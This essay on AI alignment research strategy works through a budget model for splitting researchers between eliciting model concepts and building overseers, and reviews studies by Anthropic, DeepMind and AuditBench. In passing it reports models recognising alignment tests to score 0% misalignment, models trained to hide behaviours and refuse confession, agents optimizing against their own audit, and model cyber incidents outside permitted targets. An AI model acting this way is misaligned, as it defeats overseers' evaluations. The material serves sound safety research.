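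Arb Research says its researchers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They acknowledge that they mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about. The entries omit private research at companies and everything since November 2025, including Anthropic's automated study and DeepMind's debate training.

One reader also found errors in the entry on their own group, AE Studio. Three papers were listed under titles that didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The critique listed beside them didn't exist either, and its link was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had written some of the text. Arb Research has since corrected the titles, and says that its staff wrote the review and used language models only for limited tasks such as filtering and sorting links. At least two other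 mistakes remain. The entry on synthetic data credits both Anthropic's label-free study and one of the inoculation papers to the wrong authors. These mistakes have little effect on the totals, but they are a reason to check any single entry before using it in a funding decision.

Funders' announcements don't show how money is divided among research areas. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, but the headline figure isn't broken down by area. OpenAI's 2023 grants programme didn't reserve a proportion for weak-to-strong generalization. Arb Research names funders for many agendas but doesn't compile the amounts.

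### Does belief explain the division?

The public evidence doesn't show that groups that accept the pointing view put more into elicitation than those that doubt it. Hubinger expects the view to fail under long training, but interpretability is the first item on his list. ARC rejected the simple version of the view and still kept studying the inside of models. Leike is much more hopeful about the view, but his team spent much of 2025 on oversight.

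People may want to read a model's activations because they expect to find human concepts there, or because they expect the model to lie. Arb Research's labels reflect both reasons. It classes debate and extracting latent knowledge as work for the worst case, in which models may be actively deceptive, and activation engineering and sparse coding as work for the average case. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both find a reason to fund elicitation, so its share of the field is weak evidence of how many researchers hold the pointing view.

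Product needs explain the largest difference in staffing, which is between iterative alignment (over 500 people) and weak-to-strong generalization (at most 20). Leike told Filan that RLHF had made models more commercially valuable, which made such research more attractive to AI companies. At OpenAI in 2023, ChatGPT's success turned practical alignment into a large project spread over many teams, while the group working on future systems stayed at about 20 people. Arb Research estimates that safety as a whole still accounts for under 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it covers, and under 3% at four of them.

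Talent seems to matter more within the research teams. Burns developed contrast-consistent search before he led OpenAI's generalization group. After Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic published the more prominent work on weak-to-strong and unsupervised elicitation, while OpenAI named no successor to his team. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers choose their own work. These few cases don't prove that researchers bring their agenda to a new employer, and Leike may have hired people who already shared his views. But a lead may find it easier to change a team's direction through the next two hires than by reassigning current staff.

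Access to models probably explains much of the rest. A university group can train a sparse autoencoder on an open model with fairly modest equipment, which may be one reason for the 44 outputs. Researchers who want to test whether elicitation works on a production system need its base model, its training process and often its private data. Debate experiments with people require a capable model and money to recruit and pay participants. A small organization may choose to work on activations because that is what it can afford.

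A research group's beliefs influence its work more when it has no product to maintain. MIRI's pessimism about technical research led it to turn to other work, and ARC's insistence on the worst case determined which methods it would consider. Even at OpenAI, Leike's new view of generalization came with a new team to study it. Within a company, beliefs may determine what a small forward-looking team works on but have little effect on its size.

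The field's current division is therefore weak evidence about whether the pointing view is true, and a research lead has no reason to copy it. It is more useful for finding neglected work, provided the lead checks for unpublished projects first. The table shows almost no work on weak-to-strong generalization, but several companies may be doing it under another name. Arb Research names only three researchers under that agenda, so asking all of them what is already under way would take an afternoon and could prevent the lead from hiring someone to duplicate existing work.

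## Setting the split with a worked budget

A research lead who can't copy the field's current split needs another way to decide headcount from the evidence. The calculation below illustrates one, using invented inputs. It is mainly useful for showing which inputs change the answer and therefore need careful estimates.

### Dividing twenty researchers

Suppose x of a team's twenty researchers do elicitation work and the other 20 − x do overseer work. Each kind of work has square-root returns, so four people achieve twice as much as one. The size of the returns depends on whether the pointing view holds for the concept the team cares about.

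| | Return to elicitation work | Return to overseer work |
|---|---|---|
| The view holds | 3 | 2 |
| The view fails | 1 | 3 |

Overseer work still returns 2 when the view holds, because someone has to check what training selected and supply reward through long training. When the view fails, elicitation work still returns 1, because studying activations can show what the model learned from the labels instead.

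If the lead gives the view a probability p, the expected returns are

A = 3p + (1 − p) for elicitation

B = 2p + 3(1 − p) for overseers

and the team's total output is A√x + B√(20 − x). The split is best when one more person would add the same amount on either side. An extra elicitation researcher adds about A/(2√x) and an extra overseer researcher about B/(2√(20 − x)). Setting these equal gives elicitation a share of A²/(A² + B²).

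| p | A | B | Elicitation share | Researchers on elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 39% | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 58% | 11.7 |

The share of the team is 69% when p is 1 and 10% when p is 0. The team stays split even when the answer is certain, because the first few people on neglected work add a great deal.

Moderate mistakes in the split reduce output only slightly. At even odds, a ten-ten split achieves more than 99% of the best possible output, and putting either four or twelve people on elicitation achieves about 98%. Putting nobody on it achieves 78%, and putting everybody on it achieves 62%. A lead who is unsure whether seven or nine is right should pick one and move on, especially since reassigning people has drawbacks that the formula ignores.

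The best split depends as much on the invented returns as on p. If elicitation returned 4 instead of 3 when the view holds, the best share at even odds would be 50%, the same as if p rose to two-thirds. If returns diminished faster than the square root, as the logarithm of headcount, the three shares in the table would be 33%, 44% and 54%, so the lead's opinion of the view would change the split less.

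### What a decisive test is worth

At p = 0.5, the best split produces an output of 14.3. If a test settled the question before the lead assigned anyone, the lead would put about fourteen people on elicitation and get 16.1 if the view held, or put two there and get 14.1 if it failed, for an average of 15.1. About eighteen researchers who knew the answer would produce as much as twenty who didn't, so the test is worth about two of the twenty researchers.

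Real tests are worth less because they make errors and take time. A test that is right 80% of the time would move p from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and is worth about 0.8 of a researcher. Even a perfect test is worth only about one researcher if the answer arrives halfway through the period. The lead can use these figures to cap the separate budget for tests. An 80% test is well worth four months of one person's work, but a year of two people's work is too much unless the team also needs the test to score its methods.

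A test is worth most to an undecided lead. A perfect test is worth about 1.5 researchers at p = 0.2 and about 1.2 at p = 0.8.

### When every elicitation result needs a checker

So far the two kinds of work have been substitutes. Suppose instead that each elicitation researcher needs one overseer researcher to check the results. Then x can't exceed 10. This cap has no effect until p passes two-thirds. At p = 0.8 it shrinks the elicitation team from about twelve to ten, which reduces output by less than 1%. It also lowers the value of a decisive test at even odds from 2.1 researchers to 1.7, because the lead could no longer put more than ten researchers on elicitation after a favorable result.

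This version assumes that people who check results also do a full share of other overseer work. If checking took all their time, each elicitation researcher would in effect take up two people, and the best number at p = 0.5 would fall from eight to between two and three. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so a lead should record how many hours checking takes.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a reason to expect the dependence. They discuss training AI agents for research tasks that people are bad at judging. A developer who relies on generalization from easier tasks needs either a theory that predicts that generalization, which nobody has yet, or a better way to evaluate the real task, such as scalable oversight, which they suggest.

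### Setting p for each concept

The probability that the pointing view is right differs widely between concepts, so a lead can estimate it separately for each one by multiplying the probabilities of the view's four claims. The numbers below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by 0.1 or 0.2.

| Claim | Factual correctness | Instruction-following | Character |
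|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weak supervision can reach it | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The method picks out the right concept | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The model acts on it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| p | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Elicitation share | 42% | 27% | 25% |

The main doubt about factual correctness is whether a method finds truth or a more prominent feature. Instruction-following scores lower on the first two claims because weak labels have worked poorly there and developers choose many of the standards themselves. Character is easy to change with narrow training data, but the change may not hold in every context or last through long reinforcement learning. If a model will get only brief fine-tuning, a score of 0.9 would be fairer for character on the last claim, and the elicitation share would rise from 25% to 35%.

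The lowest number in each column shows where to test first. Evidence for a claim that is already likely hardly changes the budget.

Leads should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe, but all assume that the persona selection model is right. If the papers were independent and each favoured a conclusion by two to one, together they would favour it by about 1,000 to one. Because they share an assumption, the ten may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Much of the evidence on character has this weakness, because many experiments use the same few datasets and similar test questions.

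### Setting the returns

The returns are easiest to estimate from a team's own recent work. Suppose four people do elicitation work and sixteen do overseer work on a task where PGR is 0.6 and the gap is 20 points. The last person to join the elicitation side raised PGR by 0.1 in a year, which added 2 points to the trained model's accuracy. The last person to join the overseer side made the labels 3 points more accurate, which added 1.2 points to the model's accuracy.

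These are gains from one more person at current staffing. To recover A and B, the lead multiplies each gain by twice the square root of the number of people already on that side, which gives A = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and B = 2 × 4 × 1.2 = 9.6. The best elicitation share is then 41%, or about eight people instead of four. These figures already reflect how well elicitation works on this task, so the lead shouldn't multiply them by p again. A lead planning for a future model would still need separate guesses for the case where the view holds and the case where it fails.

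The same method works for instruction-following if the team measures agreement with careful reviewers instead of accuracy. The team should choose cases where doing what the user asked and pleasing the user lead to different answers. For character, the team could measure the fall in bad answers to broad questions, including questions that resemble the training data. In each case, one person's year of work gives a very noisy estimate, and a lucky result could easily double it. Because the formula squares the returns, doubling A raises a 41% share to 74%. It is safer to average several projects and move the split only part of the way towards the result.

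### Allowing for work that others already do

If other groups publish results that a team can use, the team gains less by producing its own. Let e be the number of outside elicitation researchers whose work replaces something the team would otherwise do, and o the corresponding number for overseer work. The output becomes A√(x + e) + B√(20 − x + o), and the best share now applies to all researchers, inside and outside the team. With p = 0.5, e = 6 and o = 2, elicitation should have 39% of 28 people, or about eleven. Six of those already work elsewhere, so the team should supply five instead of eight.

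The difficult part is deciding how much outside work to count. There are about four published outputs on elicitation for every one on overseers, but much of that work uses small open models. A company still has to fit and test a published probe on its own model, so it might count ten outside researchers as one or two. A funder who cares about the whole field should count nearly all of them. If 60 useful researchers already work on elicitation and 20 on overseers, and the funder can add 20 more, the target for the total of 100 is 39 on elicitation. Elicitation already exceeds that target, so the funder should put all 20 new people on overseer work.

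### What AI agents did in August 2026

Agents can now do some of this research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic released a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in August.

The experiment covered ten alignment failures, each with a small open model that showed it. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The main score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if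 there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure. The grouping by concept here is approximate and doesn't come from the paper.

| Nearest concept | Gap closed by the best method |
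|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Hallucination 40%, concealing uncertainty 39% |
| Instruction-following | Reward hacking 96%, prompt injection 79% |
| Character | Deception 82%, social bias 60%, power seeking 41%, sycophancy 26% |
| Mixed | Jailbreaks 67%, privacy violation 57% |

Each figure is the best of many attempts (about 150 in a typical run), so all are probably somewhat too high. But the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it in conversation.

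#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and a human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200. The $130 excludes GPU time, which helps explain why the April agents had cost $22 an hour.

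The people submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents could revise theirs about 150 times. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result still shows that trying many ideas with little effort on each can beat thinking carefully about one, at least when a score comes back within the hour.

A second experiment is more relevant to staffing. Thirty new runs that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as thirty others that chose their own direction. But in April, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a lot, so the value of human direction may depend on the problem. Both groups also read the same published research, presumably written mostly by people.

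#### Evidence for the pointing view

About 74% of the proposed methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs. The best method for deception, for example, taught the model to correct a false statement planted in the prompt and to accept a true one. It used pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether the statement was true, so the model could not succeed by contradicting whatever the prompt claimed. The best human idea for deception also trained the model towards its own honest answers.

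In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change. With ordinary fine-tuning and a free choice of data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Letting the agents also train the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The best unrestricted method first steered the copy's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model towards the copy's outputs. Each condition was run only once, but the results suggest that the model could already answer less sycophantically, and that the method for drawing this out mattered more than the choice of data.

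In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of a production model, the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors Sonnet 5's dataset, because the production procedure has to cover much more than ten failures and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also been optimizing against the same audit that scored the result.

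These results make it more likely that a small amount of supervision can reach a model's better traits. That was already likely, so the budget should change only slightly. For character, raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the elicitation share by one percentage point. Whether the model keeps acting on those traits matters more, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

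### Should people move to designing evaluations?

Wen and colleagues concluded from the April study that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to "designing evals". Anthropic wrote more cautiously in its summary that evaluation "could become" the bottleneck. The August study allows a better test of the claim.

Much of the evidence supports it. When one team of agents could see only a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A larger trial on jailbreaks also found almost no average gain on benchmarks the agents hadn't optimized for. Whether the agents produced a useful method depended on what people had chosen to measure.

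Weak checks also let damage through. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The paper's first version said the methods preserved capability, and the revised one says they "largely" did. With 200 test prompts, the rule detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and halving that threshold would take about four times as many prompts. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, a check for excessive refusals was more effective. The submission with the highest safety score, 48, failed the check because it refused too many harmless requests, and the best submission that passed scored 22.

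In a recent example from production models, Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets.

But the study also shows how much easier evaluation is when the benchmarks already exist. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers before accepting each benchmark. For roughly fifty safety benchmarks, that is about 2,500 items. At three minutes each, the work would take about 125 hours, or three working weeks, not counting the candidates they rejected. Other researchers spent far longer writing the benchmarks. A team working on failures that nobody has measured would have to write its own before the agents had anything to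 optimize.

Some alignment questions have no suitable score. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes empirical research from conceptual research, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it" and have a weaker record of reaching agreement. Deciding what would count as honesty in a system that understands more than its users is partly a conceptual question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people must still judge how far a good score reflects the property they care about, and that agents trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers miss. They also list allocating resources between research directions as a task that is hard to judge, so a lead who asks an agent to fill in this budget will have trouble telling whether the answer is good.

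*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the broader objection that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity, so more capable agents won't speed it up by themselves. On this account, moving researchers into evaluation helps only if their organization can act on the results.

#### The budget with agents

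The worked example gives a rough idea of how many people should move. Suppose agents let each elicitation researcher do the work of four, which is another invented figure. At p = 0.5, that doubles A from 2 to 4, and the formula puts 72% of the team on elicitation. But each elicitation researcher also produces four times as many results and so needs four checkers, which lowers the cap from ten people to four.

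Four people on elicitation would then produce as much as sixteen did before, while the other sixteen did overseer work. The original split was about eight and twelve, so four people would move from elicitation to overseer work. Elicitation would still be valuable, but if they stayed, the team would have more results than it could check. If agents also doubled the speed of checking, the cap on elicitation would rise to between six and seven people, and only one or two would need to move.

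The claim is therefore right about which way to shift researchers, but it doesn't justify moving all of them. Researchers who mainly tune methods against a fixed score should move first, since agents already do that well. They should instead collect trusted labels, keep some tests hidden from the agents, and look for side effects that current checks miss. Researchers whose experiments take days or weeks have less reason to move, because agents can't try hundreds of ideas at that pace. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to require such slow experiments, because they appear only when a model works as an agent for days.

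## Recognising that the view has failed and moving effort

If staff are divided according to the probability that the view is right, the division has to change when that probability does. Test results are often mixed, and people who have spent a year on a method want it to succeed. A lead should therefore write down before each test which results would lead to moving staff, and how many people would move.

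### Failure signs and triggers

Each of the view's four claims can fail in a different way, and each failure calls for different work. The thresholds in the table are judgments, and a team should adjust them to the size of its own tests.

| Claim | Measurement | Result that triggers a change | Where staff go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | Probes and fine-tuning with a few hundred correct labels | Neither beats a word-counting classifier by more than 5 points | Teaching the concept; overseers for that task |
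| Weak supervision can reach it | PGR with at least three supervisors of different strength | PGR is heading below 0.2 at the next model's gap, and the ceiling is still high | Better labels |
| The method picks out the right concept | 100 cases where a look-alike gives a different answer | The method sides with the look-alike on more than 20 | Validation data |
| The model acts on it | Probe readings just before each violation | The probe flags most violations and few permitted actions | Training signals and behavioural tests |

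If the model lacks the concept, even correct labels help only slowly. A probe can score well by picking up vocabulary, which is why it is compared with a classifier based on word counts. If the two classifiers disagree on a fifth of 400 test cases, their accuracy must differ by more than 4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Some of the elicitation staff should then write training data that describes the concept, while others build an overseer for the task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to show a chosen behaviour by training it on 40,000 invented documents about it. They chose familiar behaviours such as flattery, so teaching a concept the model lacked would probably need more data. The team should also repeat the test on its next model, which may have learned the concept in pretraining.

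The second failure appears as a PGR that falls as the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling widens. Suppose supervisors 10, 20 and 30 points below the ceiling give PGRs of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3. A straight line through those results predicts 0.15 at a gap of 40 points, where each extra point of overseer accuracy would add 0.85 points to the model's accuracy, compared with 0.4 at a gap of 10. When results show this trend, it is time to move people to removing systematic errors from the labels and training critics. One disappointing transfer, like the one to Claude Sonnet 4, doesn't establish a trend, because it tests one method at one gap.

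The third test uses only disputed cases, where the two concepts imply different answers. If a method fails this test, staff should write more such cases, pay experts to label them and search for rival concepts that nobody has named yet. Canavan and colleagues recommend building test sets around the difficulties of the most important intended uses.

To test the fourth claim, the team needs to know what the model represented when it misbehaved. If a probe flags 40 of 50 violations and only 5 of 50 permitted actions, the model usually represented the limit and crossed it anyway. If the probe flags only 8 of the 50 violations, one of the first three claims is probably wrong.

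Behavioural tests can hide this failure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction can have side effects, so a team should check that it doesn't also cause bad behaviour in ordinary use.

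The budget model gives a rough idea of how many people to move. At even odds, it puts about eight of twenty researchers on elicitation. A bad result from a test that is right 80% of the time lowers that to four, and a second, independent bad result lowers it to between two and three. Most of the researchers who move should therefore do so after the first bad result from a reliable test.

### What each mistake costs

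A team that set its split at p = 0.8 has 11.7 people on elicitation and 8.3 on overseers. If the view fails, its output is √11.7 + 3√8.3, or 12.1, about 15% below the 14.1 that the best split would have given. A team that set its split at p = 0.2 has four people on elicitation and 16 on overseers. If the view holds, its output is 3√4 + 2√16, or 14.0, about 13% below the best possible 16.1. Because output in this model grows with the square root of team size, either mistake reduces output as much as losing about five of the twenty researchers.

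These losses are nearly equal, assuming the team discovers both mistakes equally fast. But a team with too few people on elicitation will see other groups publish methods that work while its own labels remain expensive. A team that has elicited the wrong concept may see nothing unusual, because its scores on checkable questions stay high. If the first team notices after one year and the second after three, the first loses 13% of a year's output and the second loses 44%.

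The wrong concept can also do damage unnoticed, for instance if developers use it as a reward or to approve a model's work. Suppose this makes the return to elicitation −1 instead of 1 when the view fails. The team that bet on the view then loses 61% of the attainable value, while the opposite mistake still loses 13%. If the view is as likely to hold as to fail, the best number of people on elicitation falls from about eight to fewer than three. If checks catch half of the wrong concepts before anyone uses them, the average return when the view fails rises to 0 and the best number rises to about five.

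The −1 is an invented figure, and work on overseers can also fail unnoticed. A judge with a hidden bias also produces good-looking scores, and no one sees the results a neglected method would have produced. The difference in harm is largest where elicited answers go straight into use and smallest where experts still review them. Where answers go straight into use, a research lead could reasonably cut back after one bad result on disputed cases but ask for two good ones before expanding.

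### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its effort in this way in 2025. It had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that the team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

#### The test

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, so the team chose a practical task with known answers. The task was to detect from a Gemma 2 chat model's activations whether a user intended harm. The team took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. It added jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests, and put some harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words.

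The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and instructions that the probes had not seen. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to do best on these prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on new prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

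The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Their scores barely fell on familiar prompts but dropped by 0.048 on new ones, or 0.039 after fine-tuning, so the autoencoders were discarding information needed for the task.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the linear probe's excellent score, although the probe outperformed them.

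#### The decision

Smith and colleagues did not consider this test sufficient reason to change direction. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing on a wide range of datasets and found that simpler methods could match several apparent successes. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

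The DeepMind team moved to comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason before answering. It said it might return to autoencoders if it found an important and tractable question for them, or if someone made significant progress on their core problems. These conditions are looser than the triggers above, but because the team published them, it can check its decision against them.

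Anthropic's Sam Marks disputed the interpretation, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a sparse probe generalize better than an ordinary one, so the result showed a limit of interpretability more generally. He also doubted that a linear probe counts as interpretability if researchers use it to classify without examining the direction it finds. Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that he had changed his mind because of many failures together. He added that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against the method, whether the gap arises because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the autoencoders are poor.

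Marks is probably right that the test can't show what a perfect autoencoder would do. But a research lead assigning staff needs to know whether the available autoencoder beats the simpler alternative, and on this task it didn't.

#### Later developments

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that their team had made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would be useful. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompts and probes, and tests ideas on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal, which it calls "proxy tasks". It aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a proxy task.

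The Google DeepMind team kept working on autoencoders at a lower priority. The same month, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training them involved over a trillion parameters in total and about 110 petabytes of stored data. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they released the tools because of a surge of work using autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviours.

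The linear probes led to the work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed the probes Google now uses to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, a difference in length that the 2025 test hadn't covered. The researchers changed how the probes combine information across a prompt, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The new techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

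Research since then mostly supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. A team that tracked only explained variance would have thought the method was working. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for finding unknown ones. That would explain why they were useful for finding the question marks and poor at detecting harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that positive and negative results on classification needn't conflict, because the studies differ in their baselines and in how they combine activations across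 a text.

Some of the effort has gone to other ways of reading activations, such as the method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns them into text. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work in the more practical style that DeepMind adopted. By June 2026, *GDM Interp Progress Updates* listed a post on how fine-tuning drives Gemini's safety properties and another on using invented documents to instil good traits. Both are close to the work recommended in the table above for cases where a concept is missing or doesn't control behaviour.

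### Telling a failed method from a failed view

If the DeepMind team had tried only autoencoders, it might have concluded that the model didn't represent harmful intent. But the linear probe detected the information in the same activations, so for this concept the method had failed and the view's first claim survived. The fourth claim was still open, because the researchers kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing, and a model can represent that a request is harmful and still carry it out.

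A good probe doesn't fully settle the first claim either. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the probe may combine many others. In the thread where Marks posted his exchange, a reader suggested that the autoencoder might have found the model's own, slightly different version of the concept. The reader compared this to a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour. Knowing that idea helps the general predict what they will do, but doesn't make them fight as he would like. Researchers could test whether the model's version or the developer's better predicts the model's later behaviour, such as whether it refuses. If the model's version predicts better and differs from the developer's in cases that matter, selecting it won't be enough, and the developer will have to teach the difference.

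A failed search is stronger evidence that a concept is absent when the method usually finds concepts that are present. Suppose a research lead gives a concept an 80% chance of being present and uses a method that finds present concepts 60% of the time and never reports absent ones. One failure lowers the chance to 62%, two independent failures to 39%, and three to 20%. A probe trained on correct labels that finds present concepts 95% of the time would lower it to 17% with a single failure. The lead should therefore try the probe before making a third attempt with the weaker method, even though the probe's labels cost more.

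In practice, failures are rarely independent, because similar methods tend to miss the same things. Failures count against the view mainly when quite different methods, including one that uses correct labels, fail on the same concept. If one method fails on many concepts that others find, the team should replace that method and keep the same split of effort.

### Investments that keep their value

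Researchers can measure how often a method for finding hidden behaviours succeeds by testing it on models whose hidden behaviours are known. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such models by giving a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

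The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A team should train its own test models in several ways, or it may choose a tool that works only on the easy ones. Traits that arise by accident in long training may be harder to find than any of these deliberately trained behaviours.

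Researchers can use models that don't admit to some of their behaviour to test elicitation methods if the view holds, and to test overseers if it fails, since overseers also have to find such behaviour. Trusted test sets are also useful either way, because a set of disputed cases with expert labels can be used to score a probe, a debate or a human reviewer. These sets must be built carefully. For example, Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well by marking all the hard ones wrong. A team should also keep some cases from another source, as the DeepMind team did, and add new kinds of cases when the product changes, since probes trained on short prompts later failed on long ones.

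Staff who can work with activations are a fairly safe investment too. If supervision has to teach a concept, they can check whether the training worked, and their probes can still screen for misuse. Tools fitted to one model and bulk labels for one concept are riskier. A large set of autoencoders is expensive up front and loses much of its value when the team changes models or finds that a simple probe works better. At the start of a project, when p is least certain, a lead should pay for the test cases and the models with known traits first, and delay larger purchases until the first supervised probe has shown whether the model has the concept.
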